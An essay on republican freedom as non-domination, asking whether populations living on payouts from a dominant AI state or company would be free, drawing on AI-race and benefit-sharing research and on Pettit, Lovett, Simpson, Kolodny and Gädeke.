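# Freedom as non-domination and payouts from a dominant AI power

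## What would a dominant AI power offer, and what is the objection?

Freedom as non-domination is the view that a person is free only if nobody else holds unchecked power over them, even someone who treats them kindly. The idea comes from republicanism, a political tradition that dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Republican writers have mostly applied it to slaves, wives, subjects and colonies, but advanced AI may give it a new application. If one state or company got far enough ahead in AI, nobody else might be able to restrain it, and it might then share its gains with the rest of the world. Some AI policy researchers favour roughly this kind of arrangement, and their reasons start with the race to build the technology.

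### Racing, and paying the loser

States race for advanced AI partly because they hope to benefit from it and partly because they fear what a rival could do with it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a key issue is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. Fear of a rival gaining such an advantage could push otherwise responsible governments to cut corners on safety. The paper quotes a Cold War parallel from AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to the adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. The three argue that officials in an AI race could similarly come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

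If rivals take risks because they fear losing, they should take fewer when losing is less frightening. This is the reasoning behind the proposal that rivals agree, before anyone has won, that the winner will pay the losers.

A promise to share the winnings could weaken rivals' incentive to cut corners on safety. Suppose two evenly matched rivals each value winning at 100 and losing at 0, and cutting corners would raise either one's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Cutting corners is then worth 20 to each, and each will do it unless the added danger outweighs that gain. If both promise that the winner will give the loser 30, winning is worth 70 and losing is worth 30, so cutting corners is worth only 8, which is 20% of the remaining gap of 40. In general, a transfer of *t* narrows the gap by 2*t*, because the winner gives up *t* and the loser gains it. The effect depends on whether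 each rival believes the promises will be kept. A rival that would keep its own promise but expects the other to break its promise faces a gap of 70, and one that expects nobody to pay faces the original gap of 100.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) supports this with a more formal model, in which a frontrunner and a laggard decide whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or to pause together. As the winner's advantage shrinks, a mutual pause becomes stable even for states that consider losing control of the AI less harmful. Moderate doubt about whether anyone can win also makes pausing rational in more cases. But when states are confident that superintelligence is possible and give too little weight to the harm of a catastrophe, the laggard grows desperate and the frontrunner self-assured.

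*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that no racer knows for certain that it will win, so even the current leaders face expected losses from an uncoordinated race. A government that might still lose therefore has a reason to sign an agreement to pay the losers, but that reason disappears once it has won. The paper also cautions that the winner may not take all if several actors reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if espionage and independent discovery spread the capability.

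### What the winner could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) surveys what such an offer might contain. The report, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to the economic and wider social benefits of AI. It sorts the options by the stage of production at which the sharing takes place.

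The first option is to share the resources used to build AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. In their summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis compare sharing computing power to the way states pool resources for particle physics at CERN.

A leading state or company can also share access to finished AI systems. It might release models for anyone to download, subsidise their use abroad, or charge less in poorer countries. Price is a barrier there. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost 20 dollars a month everywhere, or at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries.

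The last option is to share the financial proceeds. Governments could tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, companies would commit, before they earn any extraordinary profits, to donate a meaningful part of whatever they make above a very high threshold. Recipients can spend cash on whatever they need, but sharing it conflicts with the interests of the people who would have to pay. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns, with the excess going to a non-profit, but when Dennis and colleagues wrote, the company was reportedly planning to abandon the cap to make itself more attractive to investors.

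Dennis and colleagues argue that sharing can make "losing" an AI race seem less bad. If the commitment to share is credible, a state may gain more by cutting back its own AI programme and taking the shared benefits than by entering a risky contest it could well lose. But they caution that sharing AI technology may also narrow the gap between leader and laggard, and a laggard with a better chance of winning may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Sharing money seems safer, though a recipient could spend it on chips.

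The report also covers the case in which the United States gains an extremely dominant position. Washington might then offer restricted and conditional benefits even to its competitors, to reassure them that their fundamental economic and security interests would be protected. This offer matters most for the question of freedom. An *AI hegemon* is a state, company or coalition whose lead in AI is so large that no one else can check it. A *payout* is money, goods or AI services that the hegemon gives to those who lost the race or never entered it. *Control sharing* means giving others a binding say over how the AI is built and used, rather than a share of what it earns.

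A country could receive an enormous payout without gaining any control. Most of the items Dennis and colleagues list would count as payouts if a hegemon provided them. Sharing resources is a less clear case, because a country with its own computing power and engineers may in time build its own systems and so need the hegemon less.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that such offers could go wrong. Rich countries have a poor record on comparable promises. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD members exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income, and international commitments often lack robust enforcement. Benefits can also become a means of coercion. If a country came to rely on foreign AI systems for its economic growth and public services, the provider could threaten to cut off access unless the country adopted certain policies. Dennis and colleagues therefore expect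 that sharing meant to promote self-determination will need mechanisms for commitment and accountability. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, have since proposed a scheme that combines redistribution of the gains, technology transfer and controls on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

### A winner that governs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers the most extreme form of dominance in its short note *AGI and World Government* (2026). The note suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having set out to create one.

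The argument assumes that the builders can make their AI do what they intend. They must then decide whose intentions it should follow. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final word, including on how to interpret the AI's written principles when they are unclear and whether to change them. The board would then by default control the AI and the later systems that the project builds with it.

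The next step is the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. Unless others checked it quickly, the project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead sufficient for complete world domination. Forethought's examples, which it calls speculative, include automating more than 99 per cent of the economy, disarming every other military without bloodshed, and stopping anyone else from building superintelligence. The project could still hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but Forethought notes that this would be the project's choice.

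How likely this is depends on how fast the explosion runs, how long it lasts and how little the project needs outsiders during it. It also depends on who runs the project. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely candidate, because its government can watch it and, if necessary, seize it. A government project faces weaker checks, though other countries might still gain access to the AI by threatening war or by withholding parts needed to make chips. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be even harder to restrain.

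Forethought then asks what kind of project would be best if it might end up governing the world. Forethought favours a government-led project shared among a coalition of democracies, with fixed, weighted votes and an explicitly interim constitution that members must renegotiate after some years. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits from AGI and credible reassurance that nobody will violate their sovereignty later. This is partly because a country that expects to end up under a world government it did not choose might steal the AI, skimp on safety to catch up, or launch a military strike. Forethought remains reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project.

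Under this plan, members share control, while outsiders get a payout and a promise. Forethought describes the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications and holds these recommendations weakly. It claims only that the prospect of a world government makes them more attractive than they would otherwise be, and leaves open whether they are right all things considered. The note is still a serious attempt to work out what a decent dominant power would owe the people it does not answer to, which in large part is a payout.

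### The kind master

On a common view of freedom, whether outsiders who accepted such an offer would be free depends on what the hegemon then does to them. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called this view negative liberty, and philosophers now usually call it freedom as non-interference. It holds that people are free to the extent that others leave their choices alone. Interference means deliberately removing, blocking or worsening someone's options. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, also counts deceiving someone about their options and credibly threatening to change them. By this standard, a hegemon that paid everyone and interfered with no one would not take away anyone's freedom.

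Republicans think the standard is wrong, and their best-known argument concerns a slave with a kind master. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the law lets the master treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, and he could whip them on a whim, but he is well-meaning and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is non-interference, his slaves have a good deal of it, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. A slave who learns to read the master's moods and stay on his good side also becomes freer as his skill improves. According to the entry, such slaves are better off in some respect, but many people find it hard to accept that they are more free.

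Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, sets out the logic behind the example. Slavery is a paradigm of unfreedom, so we have reason to reject a theory that cannot explain why the slave is unfree. The argument will not persuade someone who is willing to say that a slave whom nobody interferes with is fairly free.

Republicans locate the slave's unfreedom in the master's power, whether or not he uses it. Philip Pettit, the Princeton philosopher who has done most to develop the view, gave it a three-part definition in his 1997 book *Republicanism*, which Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, quotes. One party dominates another "to the extent that" three conditions hold:

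1. The first party is able to interfere with the second.
2. It can do so "on an arbitrary basis".
3. The interference would fall on at least some of the choices open to the second party.

The kind master meets all three conditions. He has the capacity to whip or sell his slaves, and the definition doesn't require him to use it. He could do so on an arbitrary basis because the slaves can invoke nothing that restrains him, though philosophers dispute what counts as a restraint. He could also interfere in ordinary choices about where to go, what to say and how to spend the day. The words "to the extent that" make domination a matter of degree, so a reform that cut back the master's legal powers would leave his slaves somewhat freer even if he treated them the same as before.

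In Pettit's current example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but allows the worker to say anything at election time. The worker then speaks freely in one sense, but only because the employer permits it, so Pettit would say that the worker has latitude but not liberty.

The same reasoning applies to whole peoples. An empire might govern a colony so lightly that its subjects hardly notice, and after independence their own government might pass more laws than the empire did. If freedom is non-interference, independence has made them less free. The eighteenth-century writer Joseph Priestley thought the lightly taxed American colonists were still in servitude, because a power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last. Republicans therefore have little interest in finding better masters. They want to make the master "less of a master", as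 the encyclopedia puts it, by curbing his power or reducing his subjects' dependence on him.

Other moral theories may judge the hegemon's offer differently. Utilitarianism is the view that the right choice produces the most welfare overall. Contractualism is the view that arrangements are right if they rest on terms that each person affected could accept, or could not reasonably reject.

A dominant AI power might make the people it pays richer than any in history. The republican objection is that it could still interfere in their lives at will, however generous it is and however rarely it does so.

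## When does power over someone count as domination?

Not all power over other people is domination. Judges can fine people, landlords can end leases, and a strong neighbour could break down the door. If republicans objected to all of this as they object to slavery, few people would take them seriously. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018). Whether people who live on payouts have a real grievance depends on what republicans think domination requires besides power.

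### Lovett's three conditions

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett holds that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them. His account at that stage had three conditions: dependency, an imbalance of power, and arbitrariness.

A person is more dependent on a relationship the harder it would be to leave. An employee who could easily find an equally good job barely depends on her employer, and Lovett thinks the employer's power over her probably falls short of domination. A worker in a town with a single factory depends on it far more. An imbalance exists when one party has more power over the other than the other has in return. Republicans disagree most about the condition of arbitrariness, which is the lack of an adequate restraint on power.

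Dependency and imbalance of power may be the same thing. One party's power over another sometimes consists only in controlling something the other cannot get elsewhere. That seems true of a hegemon whose payments are someone's only income.

Lovett has since given up the imbalance condition because of an example from the philosopher Andreas Schmidt. Two equally fast gunslingers live outside any law. Whoever draws first can kill the other, so Schmidt thinks that each dominates the other although neither is stronger. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae describes a tempting reply, that equals keep each other's power in check because each can credibly threaten to retaliate. MacRae himself thinks that the gunslingers depend on each other's arbitrary will without dominating each other. In his view, slaves and subjects always complained of their unequal status.

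A hegemon by definition has far more power than the people it pays, so the imbalance condition doesn't undermine the republican complaint. But the gunslinger case matters for the remedy, because recipients might acquire leverage, such as the ability to withhold a mineral the hegemon needs if it breaks its word. Enough leverage would free them if the threat of retaliation counts as a check. If Schmidt is right, it would leave both sides at each other's mercy, and the recipients would still want a constraint on the hegemon that didn't depend on a standing threat.

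It also isn't obvious that someone who stops giving gifts has interfered with anyone. Pettit argues in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that the offer of a reward normally leaves a person's existing options in place and adds the option of taking the reward. But if she cannot refuse the offer, it reduces her freedom just as a penalty would, however welcome it is.

A conditional payout can shift from an offer towards a threat over time. Suppose a hegemon pays only people who stay away from protests. A woman with a trade can turn the money down and protest, so she has gained an option. Ten years later, she has given up her trade and lives on the payments. The condition hasn't changed, but she would now lose her livelihood if she protested, and Pettit counts such a threat as interference.

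### Three accounts of arbitrary power

Republicans have given three main answers to the question of what makes power arbitrary: an interest account, a rules account and a control account.

Under the interest account in Pettit's 1997 book, power is arbitrary if nothing forces the person who holds it to track the interests of the people subject to it. Pettit meant the interests that they avow or would readily avow, not their interests as a wise observer might judge them. He thought that only a public discussion in which people speak for themselves could settle whether a power was arbitrary.

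On the rules account in Lovett's 2010 book, power is arbitrary unless it is "reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures, or goals that are common knowledge" to everyone concerned. The rules need not come from the people subject to them. Lovett imagines a society in which one group holds nearly all the power. The others cannot dislodge it, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The powerful group agrees because the rules favour it. Lovett thinks the weaker groups then suffer less domination, even though the rules do not express their will.

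Pettit's later work, especially his 2012 book, gives the control account, on which power over people dominates them if they do not control it themselves. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) illustrates this with a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she restricts his choice, but on his terms, so she doesn't dominate him. She would dominate him if she made him wait for his own good without his having asked her to.

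Each account has an awkward consequence. Lovett objects that theories tying arbitrariness to the common good turn the worry about domination into a worry about what the common good is. People also disagree about that good, so some will always experience rule in its name as rule by someone else's will. Lovett's own account led him to say that Jim Crow and apartheid might have ceased to dominate people if officials had strictly followed explicit rules. He could still call them oppressive for other reasons, but many readers will think that a theory of domination ought to condemn apartheid.

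The control account has a problem with large democracies, where a single citizen has almost no control over the state. Pettit can answer that an equal share of control is enough. But if it is enough because it is fair, then his definition, which he wanted to keep descriptive, depends on a moral judgement. Samuel Arnold and John Harris compare all three accounts in *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) and conclude that Pettit should have kept his original account.

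### A patron who writes his own rules

One case shows how much the accounts differ. A patron pays every resident of a town a generous monthly allowance. He has published rules about who qualifies, how much they get, and what they would have to do to lose it. He has followed these rules for years, but only he can change them. Most residents have no other income, and none has comparable power over him, so they meet Lovett's conditions of dependency and imbalance. The remaining question is whether the patron's power is arbitrary.

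On the interest account, he dominates the residents even though his rules serve them well, because nothing forces him to serve them. If he cut the allowance in half tomorrow, they would have no recourse. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism describes this position, in which your welfare depends on other people's decisions and "you have no come-back". The control account leads to the same conclusion more quickly, since the residents neither wrote the rules nor have any say in changing them.

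The rules account takes longer to apply because the patron decides both who gets paid under the current rules and what the rules will be. If he follows the rules only because he wants to, they don't constrain either power. Lovett denies that the powerful can reduce domination by regulating themselves. Suppose instead that independent judges hold the patron to the published rules, and he can amend them only by a fixed procedure, with a year's notice and the same terms for everyone. Public rules then constrain both powers, so on the rules account his power more or less stops counting as domination. That would still be true if he used the procedure to cut the allowance in half. The residents would be poorer, but they would have known the procedure and had a year to prepare.

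Two more arrangements show further differences between the accounts. In one, a board of trustees strikes down any rule that harms the residents, who have no part in choosing the trustees. In the other, the residents can vote down any change to the rules. The table shows whether each arrangement counts as domination under each account.

| Arrangement | Interest account | Rules account | Control account |
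|---|---|---|---|
| The patron follows his rules by choice and can rewrite them at any time | Domination | Domination | Domination |
| Judges enforce the rules, and he can amend them only by a fixed public procedure | Domination | Little or none | Domination |
| Trustees whom the residents did not choose strike down harmful rules | Little or none | Little or none, if the trustees' standard is public | Domination |
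| Judges enforce the rules, and residents can vote down any change | Little or none, if they vote for their interests | Little or none | Little or none, if the vote protects each resident |

The case of the trustees is less clear than the table suggests. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, acknowledge that republicans differ about who or what must control the power. Some insist that the people subject to it must control it, directly or indirectly. Others would accept control by people who make common cause with them, or by well-designed legal constraints.

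The vote also needs its proviso because a majority could approve a change that ruined a few residents, and the control account is meant to protect everyone. Pettit therefore asks whether people who lose a public decision have good reason to think it was "just tough luck". Residents may have such a reason if they lose a fair vote about where to put the town dump, but not if they lose their allowance because the others dislike them.

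What a hegemon would have to give up therefore depends on which account is used. Under the rules account, it could make every decision about AI alone, provided that someone else enforced its published commitments and it could change them only by a fixed procedure. Under the interest account, it would have to accept an outside body that could overrule it, though the recipients need not sit on that body. The control account, read strictly, would require it to share control. A hegemon that merely published generous terms and kept to them would not satisfy any of the three accounts.

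### Degrees of domination and the eyeball test

Domination comes in degrees. Its severity depends on how much of the weaker party's life is open to interference, how easy interfering would be, and how important the affected choices are. Lovett argues in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* that societies should minimise avoidable domination, which requires comparing amounts of domination.

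Partial reforms therefore reduce domination, even when the weaker party has no say in them. If a new rule let a powerful man put his neighbour in the stocks but not whip him, the rule would hardly be just, but the man would no longer decide everything alone. Lovett's more recent work similarly allows that almost any public constraint on one party's ability to frustrate another's choices might reduce domination.

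If domination comes in degrees, republicans need to say how much is too much. Pettit starts with the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a flourishing life in a given society. His examples include managing your own affairs, speaking and associating with others, moving house, making contracts and having access to material resources. He thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects these choices, and that everyone should have an adequate and equal level of security in them. A hegemon that could stop someone's only income would threaten at least their access to material resources, and probably several other basic liberties, because people without money have trouble moving house or turning down a bad contract.

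The eyeball test is Pettit's rough measure of whether security is adequate. People pass if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. They do not need absolute protection. Pettit allows that trivial penalties may not matter, and that social norms or the prospect of disgrace will sometimes be enough to restrain the rich.

The test depends on whether people have reason to fear or defer to others, not on how they feel. A defiant resident who insults the patron every morning still fails if he could cut off her allowance for it, while a timid resident who bows to everyone can pass if her allowance is safe. Pettit doesn't count deference that comes from wanting to win someone's affection or patronage, so a resident who flatters the patron in the hope of an extra gift doesn't fail for that reason. She does fail if she flatters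 him to keep the allowance she lives on and he could take it away at will. In practice, a resident may flatter him for both reasons.

The test also applies only when it is clear that someone has the power to interfere. Lovett and Pettit compare it to checking whether a child has recovered from measles. If a child who had measles no longer has spots, the child has recovered, but spots may have other causes. Similarly, people may have reason to fear somebody who doesn't currently dominate them. This distinction matters in their reply to Simpson.

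Republicans also consider probability, but they don't think a low probability of interference is enough to rule out domination. Lovett and Pettit want protection that would make interference as unlikely as possible if the powerful party turned hostile, however unlikely that turn is. If a patron has been kind for thirty years, the residents have good reason to expect another kind year, but his record doesn't show how well protected they would be if he changed.

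### Simpson's impossibility argument

Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, uses two of Pettit's own commitments to argue that nobody can ever be free in Pettit's sense.

One commitment is that a master's self-restraint is not enough to prevent domination. Even a master who sincerely believes that interfering would be wrong could still interfere, so Pettit requires a check from outside the master's will. The other commitment is that the people must be able to check the state, which protects citizens from each other but is strong enough to dominate them itself. They need the power to resist it through votes, protests and ultimately revolution. Citizens can hold this power only together, although they aren't organised as a company or a government is. Simpson calls such a group a team.

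Simpson then imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. No single master could interfere with the slave, but any two could together. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, because he does as he likes only with their joint permission and would be wise to stay on good terms with all of them.

His real-life counterpart is a young Dalit (a member of the group India's caste system treated as untouchable) who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off any one attacker but not several. Suppose all the villagers have sincerely stopped believing in caste, and he no longer even thinks about the danger. According to Simpson, only the villagers' beliefs have changed, and Pettit doesn't accept that a master's good beliefs set his slave free.

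The people around any of us could overpower us by joining forces. Simpson draws a dilemma from this. If people who have not yet joined forces already have the power to interfere, then the people around us dominate us all. If they don't, then citizens who have not yet organised a resistance have no power to check the state, and the state dominates us all. Simpson concludes that we should abandon Pettit's demand for an external check, and that any attainable freedom will have to rely partly on other people's decency, which he calls civic virtue.

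Lovett and Pettit reply that not every group that could form has the power to act. In their example, a woman jogs through a park every evening past many people's homes. Two residents would be enough to attack her, but one would not. Even if two of them wanted to, they could not do it together unless each knew that the other wanted to and both knew of some obvious plan, such as where to meet. Without this shared knowledge and a plan, they are what Lovett and Pettit call a merely potential team, which has no power over her yet. If the knowledge and the plan would be there as soon as the two wanted to attack, they are a capable team and dominate her, whether or not they ever attack.

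Lovett and Pettit illustrate the idea of a capable team with a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. A Black man walks in for a coffee, and every white customer knows that if one of them tells him to leave, the others will help throw him out. The white customers dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace.

This distinction is also supposed to answer the dilemma about the people and the state. In a healthy democracy, citizens know that others will back a protest against a government that breaks the constitution. They have civic groups that can organise resistance, and they may remember earlier protests that worked. Someone who tried to rouse the same citizens against a randomly chosen neighbour would probably be condemned. In his 2026 paper, Pettit adds an analogy from Lovett. Drivers can jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but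 that doesn't give them the power to attack cyclists as a group, because they have no shared plan for doing so.

The reply works well for strangers in a park but less well for three masters who know each other. Lovett and Pettit concede that a few masters could easily organise themselves, and that the slave may have good reason to fear and defer to them. They classify this as a danger that the masters will come to dominate him, not as domination he already suffers. It is hard to see why the slave should care about that distinction. On the wider dispute, Moen (2023) concludes in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* that republican freedom may be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague to be sure.

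Lovett and Pettit's reply does not excuse a single hegemon, because a state or company already has people who give orders and people who carry them out. Simpson's argument does not excuse it either, but if everyone is unfree, recipients cannot set themselves apart merely by saying that they are unfree. They would have to argue that their own case is worse.

The reply matters more if several powers lead in AI together. Suppose no leading company could cut off a population alone, but any two could. Its people would be in the position of the slave with three masters. Their freedom would depend on how readily the companies could act together, and companies that already share standards bodies and security contacts could probably coordinate quickly.

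The same conditions apply to the recipients' own leverage. Even a billion people who would all suffer if a hegemon broke its promise could check it only if they knew that others would resist, and how.

Simpson also considers whether something without a will of its own could protect people, so that their safety would not depend on anyone's permission. He rejects social norms because disapproval alone does not deter enough people, and somebody has to impose any heavier penalty. He adds that machines might one day provide this protection. A hegemon could apply this idea by automating its payouts so that no official decided whom to pay, but this would protect the recipients only if the hegemon could not reprogram the system or switch it off.

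### Domination or inferiority?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks that republicans choose the right examples but misdescribe what is wrong in those cases. In his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, he argues that the basic complaint of slaves and of people at the bottom of a caste system is that they rank beneath other people, which he calls subordination. Simpson also finds this explanation attractive. He suggests that a slave who knows his master will never interfere has no reason to be obsequious, and that the relationship is corrupt because one man is still the other's inferior.

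In his 2026 reply to Kolodny, Pettit explains how subordination differs from domination. Being in someone's power is only one source of subordination. A person can also be subordinate through having less influence over third parties, or through getting less respect for no good reason. Subordination exists only between individual human beings who deal with each other, since on Kolodny's view it makes no sense to rank a person below an organisation. It also depends on attitudes, because a difference in power becomes subordination when the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or when the weaker party submits. Subordination is much less objectionable when it is "tempered", for instance by being brief, limited in scope or easy to escape.

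Kolodny objects that republicans worry about what might happen in another possible world, when they should look at how people are treated in this one. He also argues, much as Simpson does, that their view makes domination inescapable, because any set of people might unite with hostile intent.

Pettit answers both charges by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. If it is possible *for* an employer to fire a worker who speaks out, the employer already has that power. If it is only possible *that* someone will later gain such power over the worker, this is a risk, and it matters in proportion to its likelihood. Republicans object to power that already exists. The answer seems logically right, but it inherits the difficulty about the three masters, where the two kinds of possibility nearly coincide.

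Pettit then turns to the remedies, using the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If subordination were the whole problem, it would be enough for Torvald to be entirely well-meaning and perhaps to regret the power that the law gives him. Pettit thinks this view makes a much weaker case for changing the law than the republican view does. It also puts an odd burden on the weaker party, because if Nora could end her subordination by refusing to submit, she would be partly to blame for it when she didn't refuse.

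Pettit's case that republicans have identified the *main* wrong in slavery is less decisive. He argues that words such as "master" and "servitude" refer to power, and that people at someone's mercy will complain of that before they complain of their rank. But he accepts that the same examples can support both ideals, and he quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who calls the wrongness of slavery and caste "heavily overdetermined". Someone could reasonably object to both domination and inferiority.

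The two views lead to different complaints about payouts. On Kolodny's view, a company or a state cannot subordinate the people it pays, so their complaint would have to be against the individuals who run it. He argues this way about governments, observing that the state "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Those individuals could resolve the complaint by meeting certain conditions, such as using their power only for impersonal reasons, being bound by their own decisions, and being accountable to the people affected. Pettit suspects that Kolodny would let them meet these conditions voluntarily. If so, conscientious directors could resolve the complaint without giving up any power, which no republican would accept.

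Kolodny also says a weaker party can submit by feeling grateful or indebted to the stronger one for using its power kindly. On his view, a population that thanked the hegemon's leaders every month for its income would be subordinate to them partly because it thanked them. People who received the same money from an anonymous system, and never thought about who ran it, might not be subordinate. Pettit would say both populations are equally dominated, since people can be in someone's power without knowing it.

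Pettit and Kolodny could also disagree about a successful reform. Suppose recipients win payments that a court will enforce and that the hegemon cannot alter without their consent, but its citizens still look down on them as people who live on charity. Pettit could say nobody dominates them, at least as far as their income goes, while Kolodny would say they still have a grievance.

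## Is it countries or people who are dominated?

Most people who lived on a hegemon's payout might never deal with the hegemon the way a slave deals with a master or a worker with an employer. The money could go from the hegemon's treasury to their government's. The hegemon would then have power over their government, but it isn't obvious that this would make the citizens less free, especially if their government never answered to them.

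In his 1997 book, Pettit held that only individual people can be dominated, although someone may dominate them by targeting a group they belong to. From 2010 he extended the theory to relations between states.

### How power over a state reaches its citizens

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) assumes that the world will remain divided into separate states. A state that dissolved itself would only let another take its territory, and he thinks all states are very unlikely to dissolve together. He defines a people as everyone whom a state rules and in whose name it claims to act, whether or not they share a culture.

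A people can be unfree because its own state has unchecked power over it, even if that state protects its subjects well from one another, as a benevolent despot might. Pettit calls this public domination. A people that controls its own state can still be unfree if some outside body has unchecked power over that state.

Pettit objects to outside power over a state only because of its effects on people, in particular on citizens' control of their state. When citizens control their state, its laws and treaties are in effect their own decisions. If an outsider can block or penalise those decisions, the citizens control the state only within the limits the outsider tolerates, and the outsider's will shapes the laws they live under.

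Suppose a country lives on payouts and most of its voters want to tax the dominant power's data centres. Parliament drops the bill because the payments might stop. The voters can still remove their representatives, but nobody they could elect would dare to pass the tax. The case would be different if the country had given up the tax in a treaty it was free to refuse, because Pettit doesn't object to limits a people endorses for itself.

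Outside bodies that could hold such power include stronger states, multinational companies, transnational churches, terrorist networks, and treaty organisations such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). An army can remove a country's options, while a company can penalise them by threatening to relocate unless taxes fall, and an agency can do so by threatening to withhold assistance. An AI hegemon, whether a state or a company, could therefore dominate a people without sending soldiers.

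Pettit limits countries' claim to freedom to "sovereign liberties", the choices that every people could exercise at the same time. These liberties exclude bullying other countries and exhausting shared resources such as fish stocks. States would have to settle the full list through long debate, and they might well agree to exclude building dangerous AI. But a ban that bound everyone except the hegemon would not meet Pettit's standard, because the hegemon would keep a choice that it denied to others.

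His rough measure of a people's freedom is the straight-talk test, a counterpart to the eyeball test for individuals. Countries pass if their representatives can deal frankly with one another and none has to adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". A country fails if its finance minister shows her budget to the hegemon's ambassador before she shows it to parliament, even if the ambassador never asks for a change.

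Pettit wants an international order that defines the sovereign liberties and enforces them, restrains multinational companies, and provides shared goods such as public health. Strong states may sway global bodies, so he thinks weaker states should also band together. He thinks states should help countries whose governments fail to provide for basic welfare, and try to get those governments working again. They should do this jointly, because a single benefactor "might make the assisted people dependent on its goodwill and effectively dominate them". A hegemon's payout would be an extreme case of this risk.

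The order Pettit describes would be weakest against a hegemon. It depends on states that can jointly restrain any one of them, and on governments that care about their reputation, since Pettit expects a state that ignores the ideal to lose influence over others. Nobody can restrain a hegemon, and it might not need much of that influence. Pettit's order could help prevent a hegemon from arising, or bind one while it still needed other countries, but it would help less afterwards.

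### Governments that do not represent their people

*The Domination of States* (Gädeke 2016) reconstructs Pettit's earlier view from his work up to 2015. On this reading, he gave protection from outside domination only to states that represent their people. A state does not qualify if it oppresses its citizens or cannot provide basic services, though an undemocratic state may qualify if it functions and does not oppress them. Pettit thought it would be "madness" to treat an oppressive state's freedom from outside domination as an ideal, because that could license mass murder. But he held that every people has a claim against outside domination, however its state is organised.

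It is hard to see how people under a dictator could have such a claim if outsiders may control the dictator's state. Gädeke considers two explanations. One is that the country has no people in the relevant sense, only a collection of individuals, so power over the state affects only the rulers. The other is that it does have a people, who may gain more than they lose when outsiders control their rulers.

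To argue against the idea that there is no people, she uses Pettit's own work with the philosopher Christian List on how groups can act as agents. That work starts from the problem that a group's majority votes can contradict each other. For example, three ministers agree to accept a payout only if the money is reliable and the conditions are harmless. One believes both, another believes only that the money is reliable, and the third believes only that the conditions are harmless. Each claim wins a vote by two to one, so the cabinet should accept. But if the ministers vote directly on accepting, two of them vote no.

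A group that wants consistent decisions therefore can't just add up its members' opinions on every question, and may reach a decision that most of them reject. Gädeke infers that people can be unfree specifically in what they do together. No single musician can choose to perform Mahler's fifth symphony, and no single citizen can choose to have a free national health system. Someone with power over the orchestra or the state can take these choices away, even if every member's private life remains secure.

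Pettit's theory of groups counts largely passive people as members as long as they have some power to protest, so it can include people under a dictator, even though they hardly seem to decide anything together. Gädeke adds that citizens can't leave their state as easily as they might leave a club, so it matters a great deal whether they could take over its institutions and start again. She calls this ability their constitutive power and thinks an outsider who controls the state deprives them of it.

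In her example, a dictator rules a small country that a much stronger neighbour dominates. Rebels overthrow him and try to set up a free state, but they can carry out only the plans that the neighbour accepts or ignores. Before the revolution, the people could not remake their state as they wished, and they still can't. Gädeke makes a similar point about countries that urgently need loans from the IMF or stronger states and have to restructure their institutions to get them.

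A sceptic could reply, as Lovett and Pettit later did to Simpson, that a group which might form but has no shared plan has no power yet, so an outsider cannot take power from a disorganised people. Gädeke would answer that she counts only a population already living under common institutions as a potential people, not any random crowd. And an outsider can wrong people by closing off their chance of gaining a power, as well as by taking one they already have.

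### Can outside control make people freer?

The other explanation was that outside control may leave an oppressed people better off. Gädeke calls this a "compensatory rationale", meaning that gains in the members' own freedom can offset the domination of their state. For example, people oppressed by their government may have less to fear from it once a foreign power controls it. Money would enter the argument only indirectly, for instance if a hegemon controlled the government by threatening to stop its payout. Pettit accepted reasoning of this kind, and so did the political theorists Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni for exceptional cases such as failed states.

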